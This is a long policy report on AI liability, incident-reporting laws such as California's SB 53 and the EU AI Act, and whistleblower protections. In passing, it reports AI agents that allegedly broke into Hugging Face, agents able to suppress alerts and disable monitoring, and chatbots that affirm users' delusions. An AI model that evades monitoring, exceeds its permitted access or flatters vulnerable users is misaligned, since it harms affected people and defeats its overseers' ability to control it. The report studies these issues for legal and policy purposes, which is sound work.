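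The suit's central allegation is in the title of a Law360 article, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the complaint accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Its staff did misjudge the June 27 alert, but that is different from knowing that the agents would break into another company.

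LASST wants a court order against further hacking, not money. It also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

In the second, much more ambitious suit, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a San Francisco court on November 12 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). To show what the companies know, the plaintiffs rely largely on warnings from the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Sam Altman on the end of the world and Elon Musk on "summoning the demon", and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

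The complaint also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Shareholders can sue over a missing warning, so a developer that is selling shares may have to give them one that other plaintiffs will use against it.

Neither suit shows that such evidence wins cases. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the day after the November filing that no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. Both suits use California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek a court order against unlawful or unfair business practices only if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It will be harder to connect such a loss to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asks whether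 anyone can sue before one happens. Still, if the November case survives the first challenges, the plaintiffs could demand internal safety tests from all five companies. Getting those tests may matter more than the freeze they are asking for.

General warnings are also poor evidence in an ordinary injury case. Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world does little to prove that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to discuss suicide with a teenager ten years later. A test showing that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations would be far better evidence. Lawsuits therefore most discourage companies from publishing detailed test results, which are also the disclosures most useful to customers.

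### When the careful company pays more

The fourth premise is about two companies that sell equally dangerous products, but a company that tests its product can often make it safer. Suppose a chatbot will injure ten people, each with a claim for $10m.

- A company that never tested loses four of the ten cases and pays $40m.
- A company that tested, wrote a memo and changed nothing loses six, because the memo helps the plaintiffs. Juries add $20m in punitive damages in three of those, so it pays $120m.
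- A company that used the test to prevent seven of the injuries faces three claims. If it loses them at the same higher rate but juries don't punish it, it can expect to pay $18m.

In this example the memo is expensive only for the company that ignored it, which is how punitive damages are supposed to work. They work less well when a test reveals a fault that nobody knows how to fix. Frontier developers are often in this position, because they cannot make a model refuse every dangerous request or behave well in every long conversation. A developer may keep selling its product in the sincere belief that it does more good than harm, but a jury reading the developer's memos after a child has died may see little difference between it and a company that didn't care.

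Companies can also be held liable for dangers they failed to look for. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), which opened the way to the American asbestos suits, an appeals court ruled that manufacturers must know what an expert in their field would know and have a duty to test their products. An AI developer that skips a test its rivals run would have trouble arguing that it could not have known of a danger the test would have revealed. The rule is weaker for new dangers, because the plaintiff must show what a test nobody ran would have found, while a test the company did run can be used against it. A detailed internal study of how ChatGPT responds to people planning violence, for example, might weaken OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case.

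Warnings can help a defendant too. VandeHei and Allen expect lawyers to argue that the developers spoke often about the dangers and took pains to protect users. According to scenarica's *The warning label*, when the *Winters* case raised the question of medical advice, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to terms of service that tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of it. But a warning works as a defence only if it reaches the person at risk and describes the danger. Few 16-year-olds read terms of service, let alone a 200-page system card. And a warning doesn't excuse a bad design if the company could reasonably have fixed it.

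Kierans and colleagues argue that good records make a developer cheaper to defend. They cite research on nuclear security in which researchers asked judges, lawyers and insurers about documents showing how a company manages its risks. The researchers concluded that such documents could significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This is plausible for records of problems that the company found and dealt with, but less reassuring for records of unresolved ones.

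The fifth premise is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. General Motors taught its staff to avoid words such as "defect". In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were ordinary discussions with lawyers and that it had not destroyed any research. However, frontier developers still publish bad results about their own models in considerable detail.

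### Protecting the repair

American federal courts already have one rule against punishing good behaviour. If a company makes its product safer after an injury, the plaintiff cannot use the change to prove that the old version was defective or that the company was negligent. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to repair a fault while a case was pending.

The rule keeps only the repair out of evidence. The memo that led to it can still be admitted, and so can the repair itself if the company claims that nothing safer was possible. California's version is narrower, because the state's highest court refused to apply it to strict liability in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a gearbox whose maker had switched from aluminium to iron after a crash. The judges reasoned that a mass manufacturer would make the repair anyway, because leaving the fault in place would bring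 more lawsuits. So in the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, jurors might be allowed to consider the parental controls that OpenAI added later for one claim but have to ignore them for another.

Developers could also abuse a broader rule. If each new version of a model counted as a safety repair, they could keep much of a product's history from the jury.

### Protecting the review

A second proposal would keep a company's internal safety reviews out of court altogether. Hospitals have a similar protection. Under a 2005 federal law, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a registered safety organisation, and a patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain it. The patient's medical records remain available.

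Judges have mostly denied other industries the same protection. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused it for a shipping company's routine safety reviews. Much like the court in *Ault*, it reasoned that companies have enough other reasons to look for dangers and will keep doing so. Both courts in effect rejected the fifth premise, although neither had data on how companies behave.

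Companies can already keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court, and some have claimed this protection for material it wasn't meant to cover. In the US government's case against the tobacco industry, Judge Kessler found that the companies had used lawyers to shield scientific research from discovery. An AI developer with a privilege for safety reviews would be tempted to call every worrying test a safety review. The hospital model limits this by protecting opinions but not the underlying facts. Applied to the student chatbot, it would protect the tester's frank view of what went wrong, but the student's lawyer could still obtain the 200 conversations.

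### Protecting the person who reports

American aviation protects people who report quickly. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator, the FAA, will normally waive the penalty if a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The programme has collected more than two million reports.

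This immunity spares an individual a penalty from the regulator, but it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing the airline. A similar immunity for AI would protect an engineer who reported that a model had escaped its sandbox, but it would do little to ease the developer's fear of jury verdicts.

The FAA also lets airlines avoid fines by reporting their own violations. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft, but it kept using them for more than 1,400 flights. An FAA supervisor had let the airline use the disclosure programme without making it ground the planes. Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. Immunity for AI developers would need to require them to withdraw or repair the dangerous product, because otherwise a company could report a fault and carry on selling.

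### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. Kierans and colleagues propose limiting the liability of AI developers that earn a safety certificate. They base the proposal on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. They acknowledge that capping liability does not limit the harm, so victims or taxpayers would have to bear any losses above the cap.

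A Senate bill from 2025, the RISE Act, tried to reward candour more directly. It would protect a developer from certain suits when professionals such as doctors use its product, as long as the developer publishes a model card (a short form of system card) and the model's design specification. A developer that acted recklessly would lose this protection. But the bill might also let a developer disclose a known fault deep in a long document and leave a doctor's patient with no claim against the developer. Certificates have a similar weakness, since a company that has passed the required tests gains little legally from running others.

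Of these reforms, immunity for prompt reporting seems the most promising, because companies benefit only if they tell somebody. Protecting internal reviews is riskier, since the evidence may stay inside the company. None of these reforms should protect a company that knew of a serious danger and told its customers there was none.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability normally applies to products, not to services or ideas, and courts were long reluctant to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's claim against Character.AI proceed. The company had argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defects lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed.

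That line is hard to draw for a chatbot. Failing to check a user's age and training a model on thumbs-up ratings are clearly design choices. But the harm usually comes through the chatbot's words, which defendants call speech. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before an appeals court could consider either question, so the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

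The San Francisco cases against OpenAI may produce a more influential answer. Another defence, Section 230, looks weak. The Congressional Research Service describes this law, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, as an immunity for publishing another person's content. A chatbot largely composes its own replies, and VandeHei and Allen think its maker probably cannot use that immunity. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the matter by classing AI systems as products and creating a federal claim, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*.

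### Europe's new rules

The European Union has already decided that software is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, covers AI systems that come onto the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The directive won't change, for example, JPMorgan's practice of leaving such losses with its customers.

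The directive should reduce the candour problem, because victims don't have to prove that the company knew of the danger, and European courts rarely award punitive damages. A company can usually escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but not simply because it didn't know about the defect. If it defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective. This presumption does less to discourage strategic ignorance, because a company that never ran a test has no results to disclose.

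A breach like Hugging Face's probably falls outside the directive, because OpenAI was still testing its agents and had not put them on the market. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes how harm during testing has revived interest in such rules. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that centrist parties disagree about bringing them back.

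### What insurers will not cover

Insurance could make lawsuits less frightening for honest companies, but insurers are wary of AI too. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. Insurers prefer risks that rarely affect all their customers at once, but a fault in one AI model could harm thousands of customers at the same time.

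Knowing about a problem can leave a company without insurance cover for it. Many policies exclude claims that arise from problems the company knew about before it bought the insurance, and in California no policy can pay punitive damages. These gaps in cover will hurt start-ups most, because few of them could pay a large award themselves.

A few insurers do cover AI failures. In 2025 Lloyd's of London began offering cover, through Armilla, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a tool before insuring it, so a start-up that has followed legal advice to keep few written records may struggle to persuade Armilla that its product is safe.

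## Legal duties to disclose risks and report incidents

Lawsuits usually expose a company's knowledge of a danger only after someone is injured. Some American laws apply earlier, because they make it an offence for a company to keep quiet about a danger. Such laws have covered makers of chemicals, household goods and cars for decades.

### Chemicals, household goods and cars

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires any company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of its chemicals poses a substantial risk. The company cannot wait for proof, and the EPA takes "immediately" to mean within 30 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. The maximum fine is now about $50,000 for each day the company fails to report.

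The EPA's 2004 case against DuPont relied partly on this duty. The EPA alleged, among other things, that DuPont had withheld a 1981 finding of C8 in a baby's umbilical cord blood for about 20 years. The maximum penalty for most of that time was $25,000 a day, so the delay over that one result could in theory have cost DuPont more than $180 million. DuPont settled the whole case for less than a tenth of that, without admitting liability.

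The EPA got far more information by offering an amnesty than by threatening daily fines. In 1991 it promised to cap penalties at $1 million for any company that searched its files and handed over studies it should already have reported. Companies sent in more than 10,000. Some of these were probably harmless results that cautious lawyers included, but companies had clearly left a lot of evidence unreported.

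For household goods, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act sets a similar trigger and a shorter deadline. A maker, importer or shop must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a hazardous defect or could seriously injure someone. A company that is unsure has ten working days to investigate. The maximum fine is $120,000 per violation, or $17.15 million for a related series of violations. In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay $19 million over a treadmill that could drag people underneath it, partly for selling treadmills after the recall. By the time it reported the problem, it had received more than 150 complaints, including one about a child's death. Individuals can also go to prison. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that caught fire, and a judge later sentenced each to more than three years.

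A carmaker's duty to report a defect starts only when it decides that there is one, which gave General Motors' staff a reason to avoid the word "defect". In 2000, after Firestone tyre failures had killed scores of people, Congress added a reporting duty that does not depend on anyone's judgement. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, large carmakers must send NHTSA, the road safety regulator, figures on injury and death claims, complaints and warranty repairs. Fines can reach about $28,000 a day, up to a total of roughly $139 million. Honda paid $70 million in 2015, mainly because it had left out 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years, which it blamed on data-entry and coding errors.

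GM filed these reports, but NHTSA still missed the faulty ignition switch. In 2007 an NHTSA employee proposed investigating why the airbags were failing, but the agency decided against it. A reporting duty does little good unless the authority has enough people to read the reports and the will to act on them.

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies with self-driving cars to report crashes. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for violating this requirement.

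### From cigarettes to transparency

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, based its case for disclosure partly on the history of cigarettes. The tobacco companies had their own evidence of harm and drowned out other people's. When Congress first required a warning on packets, in 1966, it required only a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", while a bill in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones. The weak federal rule then displaced stronger state ones. The academics think the public would have changed its smoking habits sooner if it had been better informed.

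The report concludes that AI developers should disclose their own risk assessments, because they know most about their models. It says outsiders should also check those assessments, because tobacco companies distorted even evidence that anyone could read. The report calls this approach "trust but verify".

The cigarette example is a better argument for checking than for disclosure, because the link between smoking and lung cancer was already public. PFAS would have been a better example to support disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to claim that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

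They also recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users do so voluntarily. They proposed starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, so that important reports aren't lost among trivial ones, and widening it as regulators learn more. They warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines.

### What AI developers must report in December 2026

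California followed much of this advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status and enforcement |
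|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a catastrophe, or a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; no penalty announced |
| New York: RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
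| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; none announced |

California defines catastrophe very narrowly. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the term to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside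 a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely.

Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, and they must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. If they redact a published document, they must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years.

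The law mostly lets developers decide what these documents contain. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* criticizes both the law and the European Code for the same lack of standards on disclosures about internal models.

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state judged the breach to be below the law's reporting threshold. That is unsurprising given the law's wording, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, including some in which a model acted without a user's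 request. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have kept the original bill.

A later discovery at OpenAI comes closer to meeting the definition of a critical safety incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether this qualifies depends on whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI and how much the risk of catastrophe rose, and OpenAI would make that judgement first. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a state website (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

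The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. At the same pace, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

Several things could still weaken these laws. In December 2025, an executive order told the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot repeal a state law and Congress has not overridden these. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact rules for frontier developers. Having different rules in several states makes a single federal standard more attractive to companies, and the tobacco precedent is a reason to examine how strong that standard would be. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, so it must still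 report serious incidents "without undue delay" but isn't bound by the Code's fixed deadlines. The EU has also postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until at least December 2027.

### A chatbot that deepens delusions

Suppose a large developer tests a new chatbot in 500 simulated conversations with people who believe that strangers are sending them coded messages. In 60 of these conversations the chatbot agrees and helps them find more messages. The developer releases it anyway.

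| What has happened | California, and New York from January | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds the fault in testing | No report | No incident report, though the fault may belong in the model report |
| The chatbot contributes to a psychotic breakdown that puts a user in Paris in hospital | No report | To the EU's AI Office within 15 days |
| The chatbot contributes to the user's death | No report | To the AI Office within 10 days |

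Companies that follow the Code give the AI Office a model report when they release a model. The report covers "systemic" (large-scale) risks, so it would include the 60 conversations only if the developer thought the fault was that serious. The deadlines for incident reports start when the developer learns that its model was probably involved. It is less clear whether the developer would have to tell the AI Office about an incident involving a patient in Ohio.

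In California, the number of victims would make no difference. A thousand breakdowns would be a thousand separate incidents, and the chatbot would not have committed a crime, escaped control or helped anyone build a weapon. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It would therefore not have had to report these cases, even if ChatGPT had caused all of them.

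Other laws do little to fill this gap. California's companion chatbot law requires yearly reports from July 2027, but these will cover referrals to crisis services, not delusions. The duty to report dangerous household goods applies to an "article", which a chatbot probably isn't. Securities law might require the developer to warn investors if the expected claims were large enough to matter to shareholders. Consumer protection law would prohibit the developer from advertising that its tests had found no problem, but would not usually require it to disclose the result.

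A chemical company with comparable evidence would have 30 days to tell the EPA. It makes sense not to require AI developers to report every failed test, because they find dozens of worrying results in every new model, and a regulator that received all of them might miss the one that mattered. But that doesn't explain why a developer can keep quiet about a confirmed death.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to handle such cases much as they handle security breaches, including by telling affected users. The letter created no new duty, but a developer that received it would find it hard to claim later that it had never considered the danger.

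### What the safety frameworks promise

SB 53 punishes large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, so what those frameworks promise matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

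The researchers calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audits. Most scored close to zero for plans to look for unforeseen dangers, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

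Many frameworks are also vaguely worded. They state that the company "may consider" steps such as pausing development, but don't make clear who decides. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

These scores measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their actual practice. Another team might weight the 65 criteria differently, and Anthropic has rewritten its framework since the scoring.

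SB 53 may give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Suppose one developer promises to run a test for biological weapons every three months and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both wait five months, only the first has clearly broken its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and part of the dispute was about what the framework meant. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting minimum commitments for every framework.

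### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies test less if they have to publish what they find. Chemical regulation offers some evidence of this. The 1976 act made companies report dangerous findings but did not generally make them test a new chemical before selling it, so a company that ran no tests could have nothing to report. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that only about 15% of applications for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. The reporting duty may not be the cause, because companies had little reason to pay for tests that the law didn't require.

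The usual solution is to require companies to test their products as well as report risks. American pesticide makers, for example, must submit many toxicity studies before they can sell a product. But a regulator has to know which tests to require, and it could not have required a test for flattery before anyone had noticed that chatbots flattered people.

SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the tests. The European Code is stricter, requiring signatories to evaluate their models for four named risks, including large-scale harmful manipulation, and to look for others.

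Bommasani and colleagues suggest exempting developers from some compulsory reporting if they do enough verifiable testing before release and publish a summary. This would encourage companies to look for faults, but the exemption would go too far if it covered injuries. Even a well-tested product can hurt people in ways nobody predicted, and regulators most need to hear about those cases.

The industry prefers to keep early warnings voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that overly broad reporting duties would discourage companies from telling one another about near misses. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which would have to file such reports. In March 2025 they agreed to share information on weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers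 and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

Their worry about near misses is reasonable, and American aviation addresses it by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. But information shared among six developers doesn't reach their customers. The chatbot's deepening of delusions probably wouldn't fit the agreement's categories unless the developer classed it as a weakness in the model.

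*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and concludes that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to that work, also helped lead the California Report and now works at Anthropic.

### Subpoenas

Authorities can also demand documents that companies aren't otherwise required to submit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

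Such demands can counter strategic ignorance, as an earlier FTC inquiry shows. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children. A company that had run no tests would have had to say so, whereas a duty to report findings would have let it stay silent.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in the Hugging Face case on September 30, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company less than seven weeks later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only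 27.

If that is right, investigators learned of at least 53 incidents the public had not heard about. The complaint's figures do not show how serious the incidents were. An agent that briefly ignores an instruction in a sealed test is much less alarming than one that breaks into another company. OpenAI told Boone that since the breach it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. It also said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge facing every major AI lab.

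Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. The competition law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company. If a court counted each of the 53 incidents as one violation, the total would be $265,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled, much as the New Mexico jury counted young users in Meta's case. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which would probably cost it more than the fines.

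An agency can subpoena evidence that falls below every reporting threshold, but it first needs a reason to ask. California announced its investigation only after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The developer whose chatbot agreed with 60 delusional users would probably never be subpoenaed about them unless somebody got hurt or an employee told the authorities what the test had found.

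## Whistleblowers and outside inspectors

Disclosure laws mostly rely on what companies write about themselves. Honda and Cruise, for example, left important facts out of their reports to the American road safety regulator. A regulator can correct such a report only if someone else, usually an employee or an inspector the company has let in, has seen the evidence and is free to talk about it.

### Who exposes wrongdoing

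*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck and colleagues, identifies who exposed 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the securities regulator (the SEC) 7%. A 2007 draft of the paper, with slightly different shares, reports that people with an official duty to look for fraud found 35% of cases before Congress tightened the rules in 2002, and just over half afterwards.

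In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their job significantly for the worse. Financial rewards clearly encouraged employees to come forward. American law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from companies that defraud it, which matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. The draft found no sign that these rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

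Insiders also revealed some of the best-known evidence about dangerous products. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages he was supposed to be sorting. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, gave CBS an interview in 1995. The network held it back for months, partly because its lawyers feared that the company would sue CBS for helping Wigand break his confidentiality agreement.

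Frances Haugen copied Facebook's research on teenagers and took it to the SEC and a newspaper. In her SEC complaints, she accused the company of misleading its investors. Federal law protects people who report such deception, but has no similar protection for someone who reports that an app makes girls unhappy.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused anyway, with nearly $2 million at stake.

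Sam Altman replied that he had not known about the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their shares.

A clause like this can keep former employees quiet even if the company never enforces it. Someone who thinks publishing a critical blog post would give them a 5% chance of losing $2 million faces an expected loss of $100,000. The clause also went further than necessary to protect the company's secrets. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would stop a former employee from describing how OpenAI trains its models, but not from saying that its safety testing is poor.

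In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks, to let people report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that trade secrets deserve protection.

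The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

Employees still take a risk when they speak up, even now that the exit clause is gone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues probably can't either. Some of them may now keep their own objections to themselves.

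### Dangerous but lawful

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that somebody has broken the law. This works badly for AI, because a developer can do something dangerous that no law forbids.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A violation of the law | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work covers critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
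| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of certain EU laws | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of the law | A bill in Congress |

Suppose the tester at the developer whose chatbot agreed with delusional users in 60 of 500 simulated conversations works in San Francisco and wants to tell California's attorney general what she found. SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, because breakdowns that happen to one user at a time don't meet its definition of a catastrophe. The state's general whistleblower law doesn't clearly protect her either, since the developer may not have broken any law by keeping quiet.

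If the developer had instead advertised that its tests found no such problem, it would probably have violated consumer protection law, so she could report it and keep her legal protection. The law therefore protects her better if her employer lies than if it says nothing, although users face the same danger either way.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 left it protecting fewer people than its sponsors first proposed. Under the final version, an engineer who comes across a dangerous result by accident may not qualify if safety isn't part of the job, and the tens of thousands of contractors who rate chatbots' answers are not covered because they are not employees. The law does require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It protects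 reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists.

European law is less restrictive on this last point. A worker may go public if the authorities do not act within the time allowed, normally three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent. But the report must still concern a breach of EU law.

The American bill would close most of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 to protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a danger, even if the company has done nothing illegal. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. Neither version had become law by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve them. Any bill that has not passed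 when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Employers can fairly object that "substantial and specific danger" is vague, and that staff who lose an argument about a product might use the law to continue it. However, the same words have protected federal employees for decades. The law can also protect people who report a danger without requiring anyone to accept their conclusions. The tester's manager could still tell the attorney general why he thinks 60 conversations with simulated people are inconclusive.

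Protection against dismissal may not be enough for people with a lot of shares. In larger cases, the SEC pays whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties it collects. If California did the same under SB 53, a whistleblower could earn at most $300,000 from a single violation, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo was prepared to lose.

Some employees just resign and say why. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of why three senators were working on an AI safety bill, according to people familiar with their talks. A resignation can attract attention without revealing confidential evidence, but the company loses someone who was worried enough to object.

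### What staff told Axios

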